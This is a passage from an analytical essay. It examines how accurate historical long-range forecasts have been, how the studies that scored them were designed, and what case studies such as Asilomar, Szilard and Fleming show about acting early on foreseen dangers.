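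This time longer forecasts did no worse than shorter ones. The hit rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. But the rule allows longer forecasts more error, because a ten-year forecast has to fall within a span of six years and a thirty-year forecast within a span of eighteen. A level hit rate over a wider span means that the longer forecasts were less accurate in years.

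Mullins also compared methods. The table leaves out two that had fewer than ten forecasts each.

| How the forecasters worked | Hits | Where the forecasts came from |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 38 of 80 (48%) | Three reports, on space, city populations and farming |
| Describing trends without numbers | 15 of 37 (41%) | One NASA report |
| Mathematical models | 41 of 109 (38%) | Five reports |
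| Scenarios | 40 of 133 (30%) | Mostly three reports, including *The Year 2000* |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 (16%) | Almost entirely one report, from the research institute RAND in 1964 |

This is closer to a comparison of a handful of reports than proof that trends beat expert opinion. Among the three reports that extended measured trends, 68 percent of the forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* were right, compared with 20 percent in a United Nations report on farming. That gap is wider than the gap between any two methods in the table. RAND's experts also faced harder questions than a demographer who projects the size of a city.

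Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which she estimates would be right 21 percent of the time. Her figures don't support this for experts, who were right 17 percent of the time after she removed outliers. She tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing. The experts did not, but this does not show that they did better. Trends, models and scenarios clearly did better than guessing.

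Her tables also show that 236 of the 423 forecasts in her main analysis (56 percent) described something that had happened at some point, but only 36 percent described something that had happened on time. The experts again did worst, with about a third of the events they forecast having happened at all, compared with two-thirds for measured trends. Fye and colleagues found the opposite, so it is probably unwise to treat either result as a rule about experts.

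When developments predicted by RAND's experts did happen, the predicted dates were off by ten years on average, and were more often too late than too early. Vague wording may explain some of this. For example, the experts expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but that description already fits the bazooka, which dates from 1942.

RAND's method was to send experts a questionnaire several times, showing them the group's earlier answers. Japan's government has used it every few years since 1971, on a much larger scale. When Japanese researchers reviewed the first survey after about twenty years, roughly two-thirds of its topics had come true at least in part, but fewer than a third had done so fully.

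The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these scoring problems. From 1988 onwards, he asked specialists in world politics for the probability of clearly defined events, such as a given country deploying a nuclear weapon within 25 years. By 2005, according to Muehlhauser, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones. Tetlock and his colleagues published results for more of the long-range forecasts in 2023. Specialists had beaten non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. This is better evidence about foresight than a hit rate, because it includes a comparison group. But predicting which countries will acquire an existing weapon is very different from predicting the invention of a new one.

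### Where the 76 and 37 percent come from

Karnofsky mentions two further studies, with accuracy rates of 76 percent (Kott and Perconti) and 37 percent, and says he had read only their abstracts.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, where Perconti was director. They searched for 1990s works describing the military technology of 2020 and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, the findings of an army planning project and an adventure novel. From these they drew 81 forecasts about ground warfare. Ten senior army scientists judged the forecasts, each keeping to subjects they knew, so each forecast had four to ten judges.

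The judges counted a forecast as entirely right if someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. No army had to adopt it in quantity. The judges could give partial marks, and the percentage comes from the average mark of 0.76. By Kott and Perconti's two looser measures, 66 of the 81 forecasts (81 percent) were at least half right, and 72 (89 percent) pointed to a line of research that still looked promising.

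Several of Kott and Perconti's choices raised the score. They left out works that were short on technical detail and statements that were too vague to judge, and they counted a forecast as correct if it came true anywhere in the world. Some of the forecasters were also army officers planning what their own service should develop, and a customer with a large budget can help make a forecast come true. Kott and Perconti probably lowered the score by removing conditions from forecasts. When a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available if enough progress was made elsewhere, they scored it as a flat statement that the technology would be available.

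Some forecasts on the list contradict each other. Two authors expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, and a third expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, so at least one of them was likely to be right.

Forecasts about information technology did best, as in Albright's study. Those about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. Kott and Perconti acknowledge a larger omission, that they did not count the new technologies nobody on their list had forecast.

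The 37 percent figure is harder to trace. It matches the score for technology in Mullins's study, 47 out of 128. It might also be an overall figure for the study by Fye and colleagues, whose abstract doesn't give one. Their rates of 38 to 39 percent for shorter-term forecasts and 14 percent for longer-term ones would average 37 percent if about one forecast in sixteen was longer-term. Both studies counted a forecast as correct only if it was right about the date to within 30 percent. Karnofsky's two numbers therefore measure different things, so their average would not be meaningful.

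### Why the rates differ so much

| Forecasts | Number scored | Years ahead | Judges | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000*, 1967 | 100 | Up to 33 | Eight technologists | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Forecasts gathered for the Defense Department | About 300 | Up to 20 | The consultancy's analysts | The event came within 30 percent of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
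| Sixteen reports, 1964–2000 | 435 | 10 to 36 | The consultancy's analysts | The same | 35%, or 37% for technology |
| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | 20 to 30 | Ten army scientists | A tested system, a product on sale or any use, with part marks | 76% |

Much of this depends on what counts as a hit. The share of Mullins's forecasts counted as hits rises from 36 to 56 percent if the date is ignored. It would rise further if every forecast needed only one working system in any country, because many of them required a technology to be cheap or common.

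The hit rate also depends on which forecasts are scored. *The Year 2000* had a hit rate of 45 percent in Albright's study and 37.5 percent (12 out of 32) in Mullins's. Mullins's sample included forecasts such as the number of Americans aged 14 and over, so the two studies were scoring different parts of the same book. At the low end, Steven Schnaars reported in *Megamistakes* that only about 20 percent of technological forecasts prove accurate. *Flawed Forecasts*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, describes his book as a reassessment of forecasts "that promised bright futures and went nowhere". A collection with that theme is unlikely to have a high hit rate.

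Forecasts can still score poorly under a lenient rule. The Center for Inquiry (1997) published a comparison of predictions by experts and psychics that gave partial credit for events that came late and for predictions that were only partly correct. The comparison concluded that neither group could predict the future with any accuracy.

Subject matter explains some of the remaining difference in hit rates. Three of the studies found that forecasts about computers or information technology did better than the rest. A collection with many such forecasts will have a higher hit rate than one about medicine or transport, even if the forecasters were equally good.

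### Forecasts with no trend behind them

None of these figures is a base rate for forecasts like Szilard's. He had no trend to extend and no prototype to improve, and the researchers mostly did not record whether their forecasters had either. They recorded the forecasting method, but "asking experts" covers both a physicist who reasons from first principles and an engineer who describes next year's model.

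Fye and colleagues came closest to testing whether forecasts about unbuilt inventions are less accurate. One of the nine features they recorded was the technology's maturity, which made no significant difference to accuracy. If that held for inventions that existed only on paper, a priori forecasters would be about as accurate as others. But few people forecast a date within 20 years for something that nobody has begun to build, so the study probably contained few such forecasts, and a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

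The best and worst forecasts in *The Year 2000* give some idea of what a proper comparison might find. All four of the best-rated forecasts extended something that already worked in 1967. Companies had computers, satellites had relayed television across the Atlantic, and the laser was seven years old. Of the three failures, only human hibernation had no working example. For the other two, the United States had dug an enormous crater with a nuclear explosive in 1962 and had tested interceptors against missiles. A prototype seems to have helped, but it didn't guarantee that anyone would want the result or could afford it.

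Four groups of forecasts are nearer to the a priori kind than the collections as a whole:

| Group | Hit rate | Why it is only a rough guide |
|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000*, outside computers and communication | No field above about 50% | Includes uses for lasers and other existing devices |
| RAND's experts, 1964 | 16% on time, about a third at any time | Some forecasts were vague or described things that already existed |
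| Military weapons, armour and vehicles | 65% | Many had prototypes, and judges gave part marks |
| Arb's difficult forecasts by the three science fiction writers | 25 of 62 (40%) | The scorers knew the outcomes |

The military figure is the least relevant of these. One military forecast was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, but the American V-22 had already flown with them in 1989, two years before the earliest of the five works appeared. The other groups suggest that less than half of such forecasts come true, and many fewer come true on time.

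The rate for purely a priori forecasts is probably lower still, because all four groups include forecasts with a trend or a prototype behind them, and both Albright and Mullins found that trends help. It is impossible to say how much lower, since the forecasts with a prototype could account for every hit in a mixed group. These figures can't rule out a true rate of 5 percent or one of 30 percent.

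Most a priori forecasts would not have qualified for these studies. Mullins accepted only forecasts with a clear time frame, and Szilard's patent had none. Of the thirteen forecasts of atomic energy made before fission, seven gave no date. Kott and Perconti would have excluded Szilard for the same reason. If he had named a year, they would have ignored the condition he had attached, which he had thought about hardest, and scored him on whether someone had built what he described.

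A better estimate would not take very much work. Mullins's spreadsheet of forecasts is public, and someone could mark which of the 128 technology forecasts had a working example when the forecaster wrote. Language models might do much of the sorting. When Spicer tried them on Arb's material, the obstacle to a larger study was collecting the old texts, which had taken Arb five of its eight weeks. For these 128 forecasts, the texts have already been collected.

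## Why did Open Philanthropy learn so little from old forecasts?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned Mullins's study to help it decide how to fund long-term causes. Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate long-range forecasts (ten or more years ahead) tend to be, and how much the foundation should rely on them. In his 2019 review, he reported that he had learned little of value.

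He noticed that most people who argue about long-range forecasting use anecdotes. Believers list a few old forecasts that look prescient in hindsight, and skeptics list a few that failed badly. Both sides choose their examples by how the forecasts turned out, so longer lists would not settle the argument.

Muehlhauser looked for studies that scored large collections of forecasts. He found only a few, including those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, and thought they all had serious limitations. He also gathered old forecasts to score himself, but soon decided that the results would not be worth the effort, and then commissioned Mullins.

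He chose her documents after a quick look at each. The authors had to say which events were likely, not just describe possible futures. He preferred authors who had worked hard, knew how difficult long-range forecasting is, and wrote for a demanding audience such as a national government. He did not pick documents for their accuracy, which avoids the main problem with the Szilard story. But careful authors may forecast better than most, so Mullins's hit rate of 35 percent may overstate the accuracy of long-range forecasts in general.

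### Problems with the commissioned study

Mullins's team treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which did not always make sense. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the team marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2 percent of Canadian women would be in work in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5 percent, but the team marked the forecast wrong because the share had reached 55 percent in 1985, too early for the 30 percent rule.

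Other forecasts were of things *not* happening, for example that fusion power would not become a significant source of energy by 2000. Mullins's estimate that a guesser would be right 21 percent of the time assumes that each forecast gives a date for an event, so it doesn't apply to these. Her finding that some methods beat guessing is therefore weaker than her figures suggest. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thought it might be useful for others to rescore its forecasts.

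### Forecasts that nobody can check

Muehlhauser lists seven obstacles to learning from old forecasts. The first is vague wording, and the second is that even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the true number, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. Mullins also had forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist.

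Her team could not check 326 of the 761 usable forecasts, partly for lack of time. The hit rate for the whole collection would be 20 percent if all of these were misses and 63 percent if all were hits. The true rate is probably not near either extreme, but the unchecked forecasts may well differ from the others. For example, governments keep good records of slow-moving quantities such as population, and those quantities may also be easier to forecast.

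### What a 50 percent hit rate leaves out

Forecasters rarely say how confident they are, and when they do, they tend to use words like "possibly" or "likely". Muehlhauser repeats a story that in 1961 the US military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

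The *Brier score* shows why stated confidence matters. It is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Suppose three people each make 100 forecasts, and 50 of each person's forecasts come true:

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | What came true | Brier score |
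|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% for all 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.41 |
| Ben | 50% for all 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Cara | 90% for 50 of them, 10% for the rest | 45 of the first 50, 5 of the rest | 0.09 |

Ann, Ben and Cara all have a hit rate of 50 percent, but Ann is very overconfident. Ben is well calibrated but lacks Cara's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Even Cara's score means little without a baseline, because her questions may have been easy. For a baseline, Muehlhauser suggests polling educated people when the forecasts are made or extending the existing trend, but he found that few old forecasts came with either.

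Tetlock's political forecasts from 1988 and 1997 show how misleading a high score can be. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) includes forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50 percent, the specialists favored the correct outcome 96 percent of the time and the other forecasters 94 percent. But few countries made such a declaration. Based on the paper's counts, always answering "no" would have been right on about 92 percent of the specialists' forecasts and 94 percent of the others'. The specialists clearly knew something, but the other forecasters, on this measure, did hardly better than always answering "no".

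### Incentives, causes and relevance

Muehlhauser knew of no prominent long-range forecasting study whose authors or funders had later checked its forecasts, though Japan's technology surveys look like an exception. Forecasters have little reason to try hard if they expect nobody to check their forecasts.

A badly designed reward can also encourage people to misstate their beliefs. Suppose forecasters lose points equal to the gap between their stated probability and the outcome. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects to lose 0.42 points by saying so, but only 0.30 by claiming certainty. The Brier score squares the gap, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The same person then expects to lose 0.21 points by saying 70 percent and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

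When one group forecasts better than another, it is usually impossible to say why. Mullins's comparison of methods has this weakness, because the groups answered different questions. To find out whether the method made the difference, a researcher would have to give the same questions to randomly chosen groups that used different methods.

Finally, old results may not apply to the forecasts people make now. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff had trained for hours in stating their confidence accurately, which Tetlock's forecasters in the 1980s and 1990s probably had not. But the staff wrote their forecasts quickly, often in vague terms, and sometimes about events that had never happened. Training should have made their forecasts more accurate and haste should have made them less accurate, but nobody knows which effect was larger. The same uncertainty applies to Karnofsky's argument that modern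 forecasts about AI deserve more trust than those of the science fiction writers.

Muehlhauser did correct the common belief, for which sceptics often cite Tetlock, that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years. In Tetlock's 2005 results, accuracy was only slightly lower for longer-range forecasts. The typical gap between experts' probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and 16 points for longer ones, mostly of three to five years. The experts' forecasts explained about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13 percent at the longer.

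### Does the question have an answer?

Some readers of the review objected that long-range forecasting can't be called feasible or infeasible in general, because it depends on the question. The Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody can predict the result of a coin toss that far ahead. One reader argued that an average over all possible questions would be meaningless. Others replied that people care about only a small share of those questions, and that researchers could sort them into kinds and measure how predictable each kind is. This seems right, and a reader who wants a base rate for forecasts like Szilard's needs that measurement.

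Another reader thought that researchers should first test the best forecasters on the easiest questions, because if they failed, there would be little point in trying anything harder. Muehlhauser had excluded some of the easiest cases because he wanted studies that covered varied questions, not just quantities with long statistical records.

Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used historical data to simulate forecasts up to 50 years ahead, with ranges that should contain the true figure 68 percent of the time. For economic growth per person, inflation and labour productivity growth, several of their models achieved roughly that rate in the median country. Yet economic forecasts had the lowest hit rate of any subject in Mullins's study. The two results are compatible because a range can be made wide enough to be well calibrated,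 whereas Mullins's forecasters had to come close to a particular figure at about the right time. However, a very wide range may be of little use to a planner.

Readers also criticised a chart from one of Tetlock's later projects that appeared in the review. It showed how accuracy changed as a question's closing date approached. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, so they get easier as time passes. Suppose an earthquake has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each day. A year before the deadline, the chance of an earthquake by then is 31 percent. If none has happened with 30 days left, the chance is 3 percent. The forecaster can now be more confident that there won't be an earthquake before the deadline, without having become any better at predicting earthquakes.

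One suggestion was to give people situations from history and ask what happened next, which would avoid waiting for outcomes, but it is hard to find forecasters who don't already know the answers. Researchers have tested AI models in a similar way, on questions that already have answers, but *AI forecasting in 2026* calls such tests error-prone because information about the outcome often leaks in.

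### A forward-looking study

The ideal, according to Muehlhauser, would be a series of experiments that tested several methods on a large number of varied long-range forecasts, and then waited for the results. His list of obstacles implies that each experiment would need:

1. questions that specify who will decide the answer, and from what evidence
2. a probability from every forecaster
3. a baseline for the same questions, recorded at the same time
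4. forecasters assigned to methods at random
5. rewards that make honesty the best policy

A study of a priori technology forecasts would have particular trouble with the first requirement, since nobody can exactly describe a machine that hasn't been invented. Muehlhauser mentions that judges can be appointed to decide whether a forecast came true. When the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether a disputed kind of nuclear energy technology would prove effective before 2019, it appointed two judges, one of them Carl Shulman, and three physicists to vote if the judges disagreed. Forecasters were then predicting a verdict, which would be definite even if the question was worded vaguely. Muehlhauser warns that using judges this way is often too expensive.

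The experiment would also have to be large. If one method had a true hit rate of 30 percent and another 40 percent, researchers would need about 350 independent questions per method for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

### Results by 2026

Of these forward-looking projects, only Tetlock's has results for forecasts made 25 years ahead, and he and his colleagues write that they might never have written the article without Muehlhauser's prodding. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being right, which they call "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

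A single event can determine which forecasters score better. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, compared with 13 percent among the others. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but they would have scored worse if one had. Even a well-designed study may therefore take a very long time to show who is right about rare catastrophes.

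Open Philanthropy's own forecasts provide little evidence so far about long-range accuracy. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reported that its staff had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 of them, with an average Brier score of 0.217. That is somewhat better than chance, but only 13 percent of all the forecasts were for four or more years ahead, and staff usually scored their own. In 2019, the foundation also commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) found that the forecasts narrowly beat chance. They underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

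A larger tournament in 2022 asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, about threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The typical participant did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

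These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. They are a fair baseline, but nobody could have predicted the chain reaction by assuming that nothing would change. The human forecasters also did badly on a sudden change. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent.

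Other projects are under way. *Forecasting Our World in Data* collected forecasts for the next century from 20 professional forecasters and the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* comes from a panel that answers new questions every month. AI models could make large studies cheaper because they have probably caught up with superforecasters on short-range questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But they can't shorten the wait for long-range results. More questions from the 2022 tournament are due to resolve in 2030, and its first ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2032.

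## What did case studies of early action on foreseen dangers find?

Before Muehlhauser reviewed forecasting studies for Open Philanthropy, he ran MIRI, which hoped that its research would make AI safer decades later. He thought history might show that this hope was unrealistic, because even people who foresee a danger correctly may choose a precaution that does nothing or makes things worse. In June 2013 he asked Sinick to develop this objection by examining people who had acted on forecasts of events ten or more years ahead. MIRI promised in advance to publish their emails, so readers can see how Sinick reached his verdicts.

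### MIRI's cases of 2013

Muehlhauser started with a paragraph that he and a colleague had cut from a paper because they had no time to check it. It gave three examples of people who had "managed to reason usefully and somewhat accurately about the future": Szilard, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius and the American nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. It included them because they seemed to have succeeded, but Sinick found fault with each example.

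People credit a 1975 reactor safety study led by Rasmussen with predicting details of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Sinick pointed out that the study's estimate was one core-damaging accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation, whereas Three Mile Island happened after about 500. If the estimate had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been about 2.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the study had not covered that type of reactor. Sinick also noted that the study discussed tidal waves, which later caused the Fukushima disaster, but that it ran to 21 volumes, so an admirer could easily pick out a passage that came true.

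Arrhenius is the most instructive of the three cases, because he got the difficult physics right and would still have given bad advice. In 1896 he calculated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and his answer was within 2°C of modern estimates. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to do good. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), a summary of the project, points out that people who believed him and burned more fuel to benefit humanity would probably have done harm.

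Sinick did not think Szilard's secret patent involved a "nontrivial future prediction". He argued that anything that releases a huge amount of energy can be a weapon, and that a Jewish refugee would obviously want to keep it from the Nazis. This is a fair comment on the last step of Szilard's reasoning, but Sinick did not discuss the hard part, which was working out how to release the energy. He sent his verdicts on Arrhenius, Rasmussen and Szilard within about an hour and a half of one another.

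Sinick changed his mind about *The Limits to Growth* after reading most of it. He had first thought the book was bound to fail because its authors were young and seemed to have forgotten that people replace scarce resources with plentiful ones. On 22 June he called the investigation complete. Muehlhauser asked whether the book's forecasts had in fact failed and whether it had really overlooked this kind of substitution. Two weeks later, Sinick reported that the book discussed substitution at length and made few strong claims. Its main one was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. Nobody can score that forecast yet, so one of the most famous failed forecasts may not have failed.

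In other cases, Sinick could not tell whether the action had helped. China's fertility rate fell from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, largely before the one-child policy took effect, and later to 1.63, so the policy may not have caused much of the fall. The economist Lant Pritchett believed that a think tank set up by the Ford Foundation had helped India recover from its 1991 economic crisis, but Sinick found nothing to check this against. The mathematician Norbert Wiener lobbied union leaders because he feared that automation would cause a slump far worse than the Great Depression. Sinick thought him naive, but also doubted that Wiener had said anything definite enough to be proved wrong.

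Readers of Sinick's post suggested some clearer failures. Albania spent billions of dollars on bunkers against an invasion that never came. For about thirty years the major navies treated the ram as a battleship's main weapon, though it hardly ever sank an enemy ship. Both would have been useful additions to a list that began with apparent successes, but neither is among the further cases in MIRI's summary. MIRI said it had looked at too few cases to draw confident conclusions.

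### The Asilomar conference

Sinick looked only at the Wikipedia article and its references for one of his cases, the 1975 Asilomar conference. MIRI later asked Grace to study the conference properly, because people sometimes cite it as proof that scientists can identify the dangers of a new technology in advance and prevent them.

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The lab planned to put the combined (or "recombinant") DNA into the bacterium next. The biologist Robert Pollack told Berg this was dangerously irresponsible, and Berg held off. A year later a new method made such experiments easy. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked biologists to suspend some of them, and everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on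 safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asked whether the conference shared six features that seem to make early work on AI unlikely to succeed. An effort with all six addresses a danger that is new, hard to predict, at least fifteen years away and of little concern to leading scientists. The work is useful only against that danger and gives people few chances to learn from their mistakes. Grace drew up the list after talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

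Asilomar fell short on two of these. Leading scientists were very concerned, and three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes, one of them later that year. The danger was also immediate, since the experiments that worried people were ready to run. One organiser, David Baltimore, told Grace that participants had spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Grace also found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead.

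The dangers of recombinant organisms turned out to be almost non-existent. This is unusually clear, because when nothing bad happens it is usually hard to tell whether people averted a danger or it never existed. The scientists at Asilomar had planned to review the rules regularly, and as they relaxed the rules over the years, laboratories made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious harm.

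Grace points out that calling the whole episode a false alarm would be unfair, because someone can reasonably ask for precautions against a catastrophe they think unlikely. But Grace adds that scientists who had thought the risk even smaller made the better prediction. Experts still disagree about whether the evidence available in 1975 should have reassured everyone.

It is also unclear whether the precautions would have worked. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of escape. The rules would prevent half the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if it destroyed civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month. The scientists also relied partly on weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory but proved hardier than expected.

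The Asilomar conference improved laboratory safety, which had suffered as people with no training in handling microbes rushed into the field. It also won public trust and helped scientists avoid regulation, though Grace leaves open whether that was good for everyone else. People therefore admire Asilomar mainly for how the scientists behaved, whereas they remember Szilard because his forecast came true. A list of celebrated precautions probably includes both kinds of case, so it can't be treated as a list of correct forecasts.

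### Twenty leads at half an hour each

Grace then looked for more cases with AI Impacts, a research group she co-founded. In *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), AI Impacts explains that few efforts with her six features seem to have succeeded, and asks whether people seldom make such efforts or usually fail at them. It lists only four examples, all concerning atomic bombs. Three are things Szilard did, and the fourth is Wells's novel. Szilard's actions in fact came too late to meet the fifteen-year requirement. He filed the patent eleven years before the bomb and wrote to Roosevelt six years before it. AI Impacts included the patent because he may have expected the bomb to take longer.

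Until November 2016, AI Impacts also offered $20 to $100 for each new example of someone acting against a risk at least fifteen years away. Entrants had to send evidence of that lead time, which is easier to show for a danger that arrived than for one that never did. In the offer, AI Impacts described Szilard's patent as a reasonably good example and Asilomar as a poor one.

The largest search is AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). It defines a *prescient action* as a specific effort against a severe and complex problem decades ahead, made without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the effort is working. Rick Korzekwa, its main author, spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and rated them himself from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. He then took a weighted average:

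| Criterion | What earned a high rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes | 10 |
| Complexity of prediction | The solution depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | Solutions to past threats would not work | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was grave and global | 2 |
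| Scientific concern | Few other scientists supported the effort | 2 |
| Specificity | The solution was of little use for anything else | 2 |

He also rated Szilard and Asilomar for comparison. These are some of the results:

| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | 7.24 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe, a project to protect encryption from quantum computers | 6.80 |
| Preparing for solar storms that could damage power grids | 6.74 |
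| The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | 6.14 |
| Protecting the Cavendish banana from a fungus | 6.12 |
| *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 |
| The year 2000 computer problem | 5.76 |
| The Asilomar conference | 5.70 |
| Preparations for a religious apocalypse | 4.88 |
| Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol | 3.74 |
| The "missile gap" of the late 1950s | 3.22 |

Korzekwa found no new case that was clearly prescient, but thought more research might show that six were. He describes only five of them (rows two to six of the table). Judging by his ratings of which cases deserved more work, the remaining case is probably the preparations at Fukushima, though he elsewhere lists it among the questionable cases.

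The survey includes failed forecasts. One is *The Population Bomb* (1968), a warning about overpopulation by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who said in an interview at about that time that "the end" would come within fifteen years. Another is the missile gap, the false belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. Including such cases makes the survey fairer than MIRI's original three examples, but two or three well-known failures do not show how many others people have forgotten.

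Korzekwa was struck by how much feedback people had. The average rating for lack of feedback was only 3.8, and no case scored above 7. New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes before Katrina, and Switzerland planned its mountain fortifications after watching other countries fight. He suggests that people preparing for advanced AI may also get more feedback than they expect, or that AI may be a rare exception. We can't tell from the survey which is right, because many of its cases involve storms, wars and diseases, which had all happened before.

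### How the design shaped the ranking

Years in advance and feedback account for 30 of the 44 points of weight, so they largely determine how the cases rank. For years in advance, a case scored 2.75 with no warning, 7.1 with ten years and 9.6 with twenty. Going from no warning to ten years therefore adds about 2.0 to the final score, roughly as much as going from 0 to 10 on all four of novelty, severity, scientific concern and specificity.

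The weights also explain one of the survey's main findings, that the cases fell short mainly on feedback and years in advance. According to a footnote, years in advance had the highest average rating of any criterion. The published figures imply an average of about 7, compared with between 5 and 6 for severity. The cases lost more points on years in advance only because it counted for ten times as much. Someone who thinks novelty or severity matters more could choose different weights and get a different ranking.

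Korzekwa acknowledged that the scores were rough. He gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high one averaged 80 percent above the low one. More than half the cases had a high estimate above Szilard's score. Antibiotic resistance scored only 0.13 below Szilard, and one more point for lack of feedback would have put it above him.

Szilard was the best example anyone had found, so even good cases will usually look worse when compared with him. Korzekwa also knew far more about Szilard than about the others, because Grace had already written a long report on him. Half an hour is seldom enough to find out what a less famous person foresaw and when. For a 2006 conference on protecting encryption from quantum computers, 45 minutes of research did not turn up enough information for a score. Sinick's first opinion of *The Limits to Growth* shows that a short review can be misleading even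 when a case is well documented.

Korzekwa found his leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. All three methods favour cases that people remember. They are likely to miss people who prepared quietly for a danger that never came, or whose precautions worked so well that nobody noticed the danger.

### Fleming's warning

Antibiotic resistance ranks high partly because of a mistake. In his Nobel lecture of December 1945, Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that people who bought the drug in shops might take too little and breed resistant microbes. AI Impacts says his warning came more than 20 years before anyone documented bacteria resistant to penicillin. But in the same lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) said that microbes were easy to make resistant in the laboratory and that "the same thing has occasionally happened in the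 body". AI Impacts quotes the lecture in a footnote, but starts with the next sentence.

Other scientists had published evidence of penicillin resistance before Fleming's lecture. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) reports that Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain found a strain of *E. coli* in 1940 that made an enzyme able to destroy penicillin. In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon described resistant staphylococci, which cause wound and blood infections, in hospital patients. *The History of Infectious Diseases and Medicine* gives the same year for the first report of resistant staphylococci. Fleming gave his lecture three years after these first documented cases in patients. According to *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*, he had given a similar warning in The New York Times in June 1945, which was also after those cases.

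Drug resistance was also a known problem by the time Fleming warned about it with penicillin. By 1909 the German scientist Paul Ehrlich, who developed the first effective drug for syphilis, had seen parasites become resistant to arsenic compounds. In 1937 doctors in Baltimore found that some cases of gonorrhoea no longer responded to sulfonamides, the main drugs against bacteria before penicillin. By 1944 sulfonamides were failing in more than 30 percent of gonorrhoea cases, and the doctors who reported the problem wanted the drugs sold only on prescription.

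If Korzekwa rated the warning as coming 20 years in advance, correcting that rating to zero lowers the overall score from 7.11 to about 4.0. Antibiotic resistance would then fall from second place to fifth from the bottom. Its ratings for novelty and lack of feedback should probably come down too.

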